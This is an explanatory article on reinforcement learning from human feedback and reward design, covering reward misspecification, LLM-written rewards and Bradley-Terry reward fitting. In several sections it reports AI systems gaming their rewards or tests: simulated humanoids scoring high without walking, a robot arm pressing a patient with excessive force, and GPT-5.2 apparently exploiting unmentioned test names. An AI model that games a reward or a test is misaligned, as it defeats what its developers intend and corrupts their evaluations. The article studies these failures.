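# Learning a reward function from human feedback when the true reward is unavailable

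## The problem: reinforcement learning without a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, usually by choosing the better of two. A second model learns to predict those judgements by scoring each sample, and the system then learns to produce behaviour that scores highly. The method is best known from chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) credit it with a central role in InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following language model of 2022. Researchers have also used it on robots, video games and image generators.

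Most explanations of RLHF assume that there is a true reward, a function that would rank behaviour exactly as intended. Nobody can observe this function, but each human judgement gives some noisy information about it. To understand the role of this assumption, we first need to look at ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given.

### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. A system, conventionally called the agent, finds itself in some state, takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a number, the reward. Then it goes round again. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the problem as a Markov decision process, a tuple of six items:

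$$(S, A, P, R, d_0, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

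The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, $\pi$, nowadays usually a neural network. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$, and adding up the discounted rewards along it gives the return:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

The starting state, the transitions and often the policy's actions are random, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$.

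Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, and the actions are "heater on" and "heater off". As a numerical example, suppose the room starts at 68°F, gains a degree per step with the heater on and loses one with it off. Let the reward be minus the distance from 70, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that heats whenever the room is below 70 passes through 68, 69, 70 and 69 in four steps. Its rewards are −2, −1, 0 and −1, so its return is −2 − 0.9 − 0 − 0.729, or about −3.6. A policy that never heats passes through 68, 67, 66 and 65, for a return of about −11.6.

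An untrained thermostat switches the heater on and off at random at first, and over many runs it comes to favor the actions that brought more reward. It learns about its goal only through $R$. Without $R$, the other five items still describe a room with a heater, but nothing in them makes 70 degrees better than 50.

### The same problem for a language model

For a chatbot most of this machinery collapses. The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole response $y$ is the action, and one score $r(x,y)$ arrives at the end. The response does not determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset, so there are no transitions to model and nothing to discount. What remains is

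$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. Specialists call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine: one pull, one payout. One can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, and a conversation of several turns brings back a longer horizon. Even with token-by-token actions, though, the usual reward covers the response as a whole, and Lambert notes that implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$ so that every token counts as part of the same action. The policy also has a head start on the thermostat's, since it begins as a language model that already writes fluent text.

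Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and the user prefers that response. RLHF starts from records like this one, which contain a prompt, two responses and the user's preference between them, but no reward value $r(x,y)$.

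### A person in place of the reward

Formally, RLHF keeps the decision problem of reinforcement learning but removes the reward signal and lets the agent ask for feedback instead. In Kaufmann and colleagues' formulation, the agent can send queries to an "oracle", in practice a human labeller, and each query returns a label that gives some information about the reward. Most often the query is a pair of trajectories, or of short segments from them, and the label marks the better one. In the heated room example, the occupant compares two temperature charts and picks the better one.

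*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) is more explicit, replacing $R$ in the tuple with a function, also written $\rho$, that gives the probability that the expert prefers one trajectory to another. The preferences are probabilistic because the expert can err. The agent does not know this function and sees only a finite set of preferences sampled from it.

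Having a person score every action directly is impractical, mainly because of the time it would take. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could grade. The agent would also have to wait for each score, and people struggle to give consistent numbers. Instead, the labeller answers comparatively few queries, a model fitted to the answers does the rest of the scoring, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the model's scores.

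Wirth and colleagues' tuple contains no true reward. It allows for an expert with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The true reward enters only when a researcher assumes that a hidden $R$ produced the preferences. Recent papers often make this assumption in their opening definitions. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) defines $r$ as the ground-truth reward "from which preferences are generated". *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) defines an ordinary decision problem with a reward, then assumes that the reward is unknown. The notation does not settle whether people's preferences must come from such a function.

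### Three rewards that are easy to confuse

Suppose the occupant likes 70 degrees by day, prefers a cold bedroom and wants to keep the gas bill down. The **true reward** is the function that would rank every possible day of heating exactly as she intends, given all these preferences. She could not write it down, and may never have thought about most of the cases it covers.

The **hand-written reward** is the one an engineer specifies directly, usually as code. An example is "minus the distance from 70", which anybody can read but which gives the wrong rewards at night.

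The **learned reward** is an estimate of the true reward, fitted to human feedback. Here, the feedback is her choices between charts. The estimate may be accurate for nights, provided some of the charts showed nights. The network that computes the learned reward is called the reward model.

The confusion starts in experiments, where researchers regularly use a hand-written reward as the true one. "True reward" then means the reward they have chosen to score the agent by. For their robot simulations, Christiano and colleagues took standard benchmark tasks that came with reward functions, hid those functions from the agent, trained it on comparisons, and reported its score on what they call the true reward. They had first removed the original functions' penalty on large torques. A person watching a video cannot see torques, and the researchers judged that the penalty made the functions poor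 representatives of human preferences.

### Two ways of judging success

Christiano and colleagues said in advance how they would evaluate their method, and they gave two answers. For the quantitative one they define what it is for preferences to be *generated by* a reward function $r$. The person prefers one segment to another whenever its rewards add up to more:

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)$$

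Here $\sigma$ is a segment, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's observation and action at step $t$. If preferences come from such an $r$, and the researcher knows $r$, the agent ought to earn a high total reward under $r$. Ideally, it does nearly as well as an agent trained directly on $r$.

The other answer is qualitative and applies when there is no reward function to score the agent, which the researchers note is the situation in which the approach "would be practically useful". They state a goal in plain language, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, have a person judge how well the agent fulfils it, and publish the videos.

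Performance can be scored against the true reward $r$ only when $r$ is available, and then the method is unnecessary because one could train on $r$ directly, without labellers. Otherwise, people have to judge the resulting behaviour, and human judgement also supplied the training signal. For the backflip, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. If people miss a flaw while labelling, they may well miss it again when they evaluate the result.

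An agent can recover a hidden game score from comparisons, so presumably it would also recover a hidden human intention, which is the case where the method is useful. This inference is reasonable if intentions resemble game scores in the relevant ways, but the benchmark cannot test whether they do.

The true reward is therefore partly a tool for testing algorithms, and it serves the same purpose in theoretical work. The guarantees that Kaufmann and colleagues collect typically bound a "performance gap", the expected difference in value between the best policy and the one the algorithm produces. Both values are expected returns under the true reward, so the gap is undefined without one. Researchers can learn from these results how an algorithm behaves if the preferences come from a true reward, which is useful to know even if they doubt that assumption.

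### The assumption of a shared best policy

The learned reward does not have to equal the true one. Doubling every reward in the thermostat problem, for example, does not change the best policy. The true reward may even be impossible to reconstruct, according to Wirth and colleagues, because it may depend on history. An occupant might tolerate the heater clicking on once but resent the fifth click in an hour, and a reward that depends only on the current temperature and switch position cannot express that. Wirth and colleagues consider it enough to find a reward that leads to the same optimal policy as the true one.

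Wirth and colleagues give a sufficient condition that, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers take for granted. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the fitted function is a surrogate for the true reward, "(tacitly) assumed to induce the same optimal policy". The fitting procedure does not test this assumption. It rewards a model for predicting labellers' choices between the trajectories they saw, but does not check which policy comes out best when an optimiser later searches all the trajectories it can reach. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch between how the reward is fitted and how it is used can lead to suboptimal policies.

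The assumption is also weaker than it sounds, because it only concerns which policy is best. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 10, 9 and 0, and learned returns of 10, 2 and 9. A is best under both rewards, so the assumption holds. But training seldom reaches the exact optimum, and a run that ends slightly below the highest learned return could produce C, whose true return is 0. For the learned reward to be safe to train on, it must also rank near-optimal policies sensibly.

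### From robots to language models

Two groups working independently gave the idea its modern form in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a policy, an expert rank it against earlier ones, and a program fit an estimate of the return to the rankings. They aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng and colleagues described their work as a first step towards combining reinforcement learning with preference learning, the branch of machine learning that works from comparisons. The field was called preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks, whereas the closest earlier work had used hand-coded features and small problems. Lambert dates the shift to language models to 2019. The name RLHF appeared in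 papers from 2021 and 2022, and the 2017 paper now widely cited as its foundation used the older term. In current language models, RLHF is one of several training stages. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, developers can use the check itself as the reward.

### Why not learn the reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, was already a method for recovering an unwritten reward when this work began. It infers a reward that explains an expert's demonstrations, on the assumption that the expert is maximising some internal reward. Because the expert produces the behaviour and the system has no way to get feedback on anything new, the system cannot improve on what it was shown. In RLHF, the system produces the behaviour and the person only has to recognise the better attempt. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often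 do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine; for example, a driver may well prefer a self-driving car to be more careful than she is.

Researchers disagree about how much RLHF differs from inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) denies that RLHF is an inverse problem in this sense, because it aims to obtain a reward and then solve the decision problem, not to explain observed behaviour. Lambert considers the two highly related and notes that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their own work could count as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward. The economics survey is right about the aim, but fitting a reward to comparisons still means inferring a hidden cause from choices,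 and more than one cause can fit the same choices. Wirth and colleagues also observe that a demonstration can be read as a preference for the trajectory shown over all the others, so the data are not very different either.

Researchers first turned to comparisons because of a problem where demonstrations were infeasible. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) dealt with swarms of small robots. An expert can hardly act out the part of one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what each robot should do for the whole swarm to succeed. For much the same reason, she can hardly write a reward function for it, but she can still watch two attempts and say which went better.

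## Why writing a valid reward can be as hard as the task

A reward function has to score every attempt the system could make, and the designer has to write it before she has seen most of them. An expert who picks the better of two attempts only has to judge those two.

### Ranking every behaviour within reach

A reward is valid if it ranks the behaviours a policy could reach as the designer would rank them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turn this into a test that needs no training run. Take two trajectories that people would rank without hesitation, and check that their returns, written $G$, come out in the same order:

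$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

where $\tau_A \prec \tau_B$ means that people consider $\tau_A$ worse. One pair that fails is enough to show a flaw. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the designer only tests pairs she has thought of, while training pushes the policy towards whatever has the highest return. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. "More dust collected is better" ranks ordinary vacuum cleaners correctly. It fails for a kind that the designer never imagined, and an optimiser is likely to find that kind.

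Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could calculate the return for a car that stays parked and for one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Presumably everyone would rather the car stayed parked, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a reward pays 1 point per kilometre and deducts 3 for a collision, and the trip is 10 kilometres long. Crashing halfway returns 5 − 3 = 2, and staying parked returns 0. Raising the penalty to 15 puts the two in the right order, since the crash now returns −10. But a real policy sometimes arrives and sometimes crashes, so the designer also needs to know how much risk her reward tolerates. Driving and parking tie at the probability $p$ of arriving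 safely for which

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here that is $0 = 10p - 10(1-p)$, so $p = 0.5$. Under this reward, a car that crashes on every other trip, or once every 15 kilometres, scores the same as a parked one. In this example, driving and parking always tie when the number of kilometres per crash equals the penalty. A designer who wants a million kilometres between crashes therefore has to set the penalty at a million.

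Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the nine published rewards. Under even the strictest, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply, but they do apply to the other eight.

Collisions are also among the easier things to score. Knox and colleagues list other things a driving reward should cover: progress, travel time, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to find a way to measure each one and then decide how much weight it gets. Leaving one out gives it no weight, so a car rewarded for progress but not comfort may well brake and accelerate harshly. The right weights depend on whose interests count and may differ by region.

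In 2021, Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure a reward's agreement with what people want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures this by comparing a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that the reward produces. According to the paper, the result can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they really think. The measure also covers only the behaviours chosen for comparison, so a high score does not establish that the reward is valid.

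### Rewards that a system can learn from

A valid reward may still be useless for training. For many tasks, the simplest faithful reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This reward is called sparse because most behaviour scores 0. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. An untrained policy choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, every attempt scores 0, so the algorithm cannot use the reward to tell better attempts from worse ones.

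Designers usually respond by adding rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to success, a practice called shaping. This gives the algorithm something to learn from at the start, but it breaks a rule in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, that designers should use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers. Some rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight papers with shaping that they studied in detail separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself. One group did acknowledge that its racing cars failed to take the best line partly because the reward kept them to the middle of the track.

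There is a safe way to do this. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a designer can add a bonus of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ without changing which policies are optimal. $\Phi$ is any function that estimates how promising a state is, such as minus the distance to the destination. With $\gamma = 1$ the bonuses along a route cancel out, leaving $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start. A car that drives in a circle therefore gains nothing. Compare a bonus for every metre towards the goal with no charge for driving away from it, which pays out again on each lap.

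This kind of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies under the designer's original reward, whether or not that reward is valid. If the original reward gives the crash a higher return than the parked car, the shaped reward will too.

Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that efficient learning often conflicts with getting the behaviour the designer intended. The million-point collision penalty, for example, may be right for a finished car, but a car that can barely steer will crash constantly and may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer then has to write both a reward for the task and a schedule for raising the penalty.

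### Trial and error

Most designers write a plausible reward, train a policy, watch how it behaves and adjust the reward. Knox and colleagues asked the research groups behind the driving papers how they had arrived at their rewards. Eight groups answered, and all eight had started from a weighted sum and changed the weights or the terms until the car drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers in detail, and only one fully specified its problem by giving the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trip. They had to get the missing details of the other nine from the researchers.

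Knox and colleagues approve of revising a reward when watching a policy's behaviour teaches the designer something about what she wants. They also accept tuning a separate shaping reward, but they worry that tuning the reward itself fits it to one algorithm and one length of training. A designer who stops when the car looks good has checked only the behaviours that this algorithm reached in the time she gave it, and she will probably train the final version for longer.

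Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this concern in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a simple game on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function.

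More than half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward whose optimal policy was significantly different from what they intended, and 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen. From how the experts worked, the researchers concluded that the experts tended to judge each situation separately when setting rewards, even though the algorithm adds the rewards up.

For example, suppose an expert gives 1 point for having just eaten, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. These scores are sensible judgments of each state, but they can give an agent more reward for never eating. If the food and water are six steps apart, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages at least 0.35 points per step. An agent that walks over to eat, and walks back whenever it gets thirsty, averages less than 0.2 because it spends so much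 time walking while hungry and thirsty.

Booth and colleagues measured overfitting directly by training agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same game under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Rewards that did well in one setup could do badly in another, and their rankings were largely uncorrelated across setups.

The game has a valid one-line reward, which gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Algorithms can often learn from it, though more slowly. Since the task was easy to put into code, the experts most likely failed because they were trying to make learning faster and misjudged how their numbers would add up. People who write rewards for driving can make the same mistakes, and they have no valid one-line reward to use instead.

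### A written reward as evidence

If designers usually get the reward slightly wrong, perhaps the system should not take it literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. In their example, a robot has to reach a target. The designer expects only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favors staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, and the reward provides no useful information about how to treat it.

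They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(\xi)$ of a trajectory $\xi$, such as the time spent on each terrain. Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer intends, $\tilde w$ the weights she writes and $\tilde M$ the environment she designs for. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

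where the expectation is over the trajectories that a robot would follow in $\tilde M$ if it optimised $\tilde w$. So a designer is likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour, by her own standard, in the environment she is thinking about. The number $\beta$ expresses how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around and gives a probability for each possible $w^*$, given what she wrote.

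$\tilde M$ contains no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives no information about which weight she intended. The robot samples rewards that fit the evidence and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Some of these rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava far less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward was based on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. A robot that avoids whatever its designer overlooked will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give. Their method also assumes that some weighted sum of the available features approximates the intended reward.

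*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies the same idea to the whole cycle of revision, in which a designer writes a reward, finds an edge case where it encourages the wrong behaviour, and revises it. He and Dragan write that for many systems this cycle never ends. Their program searches for environments that would reveal most about the intended reward and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, it sped up the process for both simulated designers and robotics experts. It can only propose environments from the developers' collection or simulator, so a situation missing from both can still surprise the developers after release.

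Both methods require the designer's reward to be right only for the environments she is considering, and treat the rest as unknown. But they still assume that an intended reward $w^*$ exists and would give the right behaviour everywhere.

### Letting a language model write the code

Language models can now do much of the drafting and revising of reward functions. Typically, a model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions in Python. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model uses the results to revise the best candidate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, presents BIRD, a benchmark for such methods. In its main comparison, Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, usually in five rounds of eight candidates.

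The BIRD researchers report that policies trained with rewards from this process typically score far higher on a benchmark than policies trained with human-written ones. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 clips and rated whether the policy completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked.

The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. The benchmark's own reward, the reference reward, favours the right posture, a speed near one metre per second and little effort. A total of 700 over an episode counts as success. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of that total, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the humanoids flailed frantically. To test whether reinforcement learning was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped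 backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well.

Two raters who knew the purpose of the study are weak evidence about naturalness in general. Across all tasks, they agreed much more on completion (a rank correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). But hopping backwards is clearly not walking, and the scripted policies show, without any ratings, that behaviour nobody would call walking can score highly on the reference reward itself. People wrote that reward, so a language model that optimises a benchmark score can reproduce a mistake people made when they designed the benchmark.

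The BIRD study also measured how far each generated reward was from the reference reward, using a distance that ignores harmless shaping. On average, five rounds of revision brought the generated rewards no closer. Closeness also did not predict the benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on one group of tasks and 0.08 on another. A generated reward can therefore train a high-scoring policy without closely matching the standard used to score that policy.

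A language model can write a poor reward even when given a detailed description of what people want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, tested Gemini 3 on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. Each simulation had two hidden rewards that served as the true ones. For the most detailed description, another language model read the code of the true reward and described it in words. Even with this description, Gemini often wrote a reward that ranked behaviour poorly, and it often did no better than with no description.

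A reward fitted to comparisons usually came closer to the true reward than one produced by prompting, though it did slightly worse where prompting already worked well. The true reward in these experiments was a piece of code, so it could be written down, and accuracy was lost in translating it into words and back. The comparisons came from that code or from a language model given a description of it. The result is weaker evidence about people, whose wishes may not exist as code.

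### Producing, recognising and specifying

So far, reward design looks difficult, but not necessarily as difficult as the task. Roy writes that a designer only needs to know how to rate solutions to a problem, not the solution itself, which is why reinforcement learning can go beyond human performance. His example is Go, where a computer beat the best human player in 2016. The rules of Go determine who has won, and even a programmer who plays badly can put them into code.

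The argument is right about Go, but it treats rating a solution as one ability, when it can mean either recognising good work or specifying in advance, as code, what makes work good. In Go a programmer can do both. Almost anyone can recognise walking, but the HumanoidBench designers had trouble specifying it. The backflip that Christiano and colleagues trained from comparisons is a similar case. Producing the work is a third ability, and how the three relate depends on the task.

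Suppose somebody had code that correctly scored every poem written for a given request. If a language model writes a good enough poem once in a thousand attempts, a program could generate a few thousand, score them all and keep the best. To score them correctly, the code would have to distinguish a fresh image from a stale one and a moving line from a sentimental one, for any subject and style, so it would already contain the judgement that the task requires. Scoring poems is still different from writing them, since a fine critic may be a poor poet, and a search through random words would practically never end. But judgement is a large part of what a model that already writes fluent verse lacks. No theorem rules out a short formula for good poems, but the obvious candidates, such as rhyme and metre, give doggerel a high score.

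Formal proofs are a contrasting case, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic. If a proof takes 30 steps and there are ten possible moves at each, a blind search faces $10^{30}$ candidates, while checking one of them takes 30 small verifications. A programmer who has no idea how to find a proof of a given formal statement can still write a valid reward for proving it, which is 1 if the checker accepts and 0 otherwise. This reward is valid even for proofs that no one has imagined. It is sparse, so it is still hard to learn from. Someone also has to translate the theorem into the formal language correctly, because the checker will accept a sound proof of the wrong statement. The checker also doesn't measure whether mathematicians would find a proof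 illuminating, if that is the goal.

Software lies in between, because developers can test a program with little effort and get a definite answer, but the tests only sample what the program should do. In 2024, OpenAI put together SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with tests, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole set may be much lower, since the review covered problems that a model often failed, but 82 flawed problems would still be about 16% of the 500.

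In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for a tool that reads Python's type hints import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. An otherwise correct solution fails if it gives the function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the described task. For example, a problem described one bug, but its tests covered three.

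The audit concerned evaluation, but the same tests would also make a poor reward. Training on them would penalise correct programs and favour a model that guesses or remembers the expected names. GPT-5.2 came close to this on a problem whose tests required an unmentioned parameter, `edit_only`. Its reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the project's release notes. According to OpenAI, perfect tests would ignore unimportant implementation details and also resist shortcuts. A valid reward must do the same. Even for short, well-documented bug fixes, experts needed several rounds of review to find out how far the tests fell short.

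### When judging is easier to learn than producing

For many tasks, then, nobody can write an adequate check, but people can recognise good work. RLHF relies on this, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why it works. Given a dataset of comparisons, a developer could adjust the policy directly to fit the preferred responses, but the strongest results come from training a reward model first. This is puzzling because the extra step can only lose information. The reward model contains nothing about people's preferences that was not in the comparisons, and generating new responses during training adds no human judgements.

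Swamy and colleagues examined several possible explanations, in theory and in experiments, and found the most support for one based on a gap between generating and verifying. On some problems, a fairly simple function can tell good responses from bad ones, while a policy that produces good responses must be much more complex. The simple function is easier to learn from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple verifier, a much smaller set than all possible policies. Fitting the policy directly means searching the larger set with the same data.

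The evidence shows only that this explanation did better than the others considered. The explanation also applies only when judging a response is simpler than producing it; otherwise, it gives no reason to expect an advantage from the reward model. A simple verifier that fits the comparisons may also be wrong about responses unlike any in the dataset, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors.

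A reward can be too hard for a programmer to write and still be simpler than the policy it trains. A reward model for summaries, for example, is software that scores summaries. People could not have written it by hand, but they could supply enough examples for a network to learn it.

Writing a valid reward is about as hard as the task when the only standard of success is an expert's judgement of the result, as with a poem. When a program can detect success from the result alone, as in Go or formal proof, the reward may be easy to write even if the task defeats every human expert. Driving and walking combine the two cases. Arrival, speed and collisions are easy to code, but the list of other things that matter has no obvious end.

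Asking people to judge behaviour instead avoids the need to specify a reward, but it works only as far as people can recognise good work. One of the BIRD policies controlled a robot arm that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force does not show on video, so a labeller comparing two clips could easily have picked that one, whereas a line of code that reads the force sensor would have detected the force.

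## From human comparisons to a learned reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every attempt the policy makes, but a labeller only says which of two attempts is better. Developers therefore collect labellers' answers for many pairs of clips or responses and assume a choice model, which is a rule for how a hidden reward produces those answers. They then look for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. They need the choice model because the answers alone don't show how much better one attempt is than another.

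### A hidden reward and a random error

People who compare the same two summaries do not all pick the same one, and one person may pick differently on another day. The usual choice model attributes this to random error. The labeller has a hidden reward $r(A)$ for response A, but when she judges it she perceives $r(A) + \varepsilon_A$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is the error. She picks whichever response seems better at that moment:

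$$P(A \succ B) = P\big(r(A) + \varepsilon_A > r(B) + \varepsilon_B\big)$$

The formula that follows depends on how the errors are distributed. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, make the standard assumption that both errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $\Delta$ for the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. If the error on A is $t$, the labeller picks A whenever the error on B is below $t + \Delta$. Averaging over $t$, and then substituting $u = e^{-t}$, gives

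$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\, e^{-e^{-t}}\, e^{-e^{-(t+\Delta)}}\, dt = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\, du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. In the older notation that Lambert starts from, each item has a positive strength $p$, and A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. Setting $p = e^r$ turns one form into the other. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

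The Gumbel distribution is used mainly for convenience, because normally distributed errors give almost the same curve but no simple formula. The size of the errors matters more, because it sets the unit of reward. If the errors were twice as large, the same choices would imply differences in reward twice as large. The formula also depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of reward, among other things.

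### Fitting the reward

Suppose a dataset $D$ contains prompts $x$, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Under the model, the probability of all the recorded answers together is the product of the individual probabilities. Maximising that product is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm, known as the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\, y_c,\, y_r) \in D} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

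A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher.

Training raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by an amount proportional to $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is now the chosen score minus the rejected one. That factor is 0.12 when the chosen score is 2 points higher, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.88 when the chosen score is 2 points lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit mining for hard examples. A wrong label can also have a large influence, because the factor is close to 1 when the reward model correctly gives the rejected response a much higher score.

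### Three responses and a test

Suppose labellers compare each pair of three summaries, A, B and C, of the same article many times. A beats B in 73% of comparisons, and B beats C in 73%. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the observed frequency, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so each reward gap is about 1. If C has reward 0, B has about 1 and A has about 2.

These numbers predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. The gap between A and C is 2, and $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, so A should beat C in about 88% of comparisons. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer. A beats B by 2.7 to 1 and B beats C by 2.7 to 1, so A should beat C by about 7.3 to 1.

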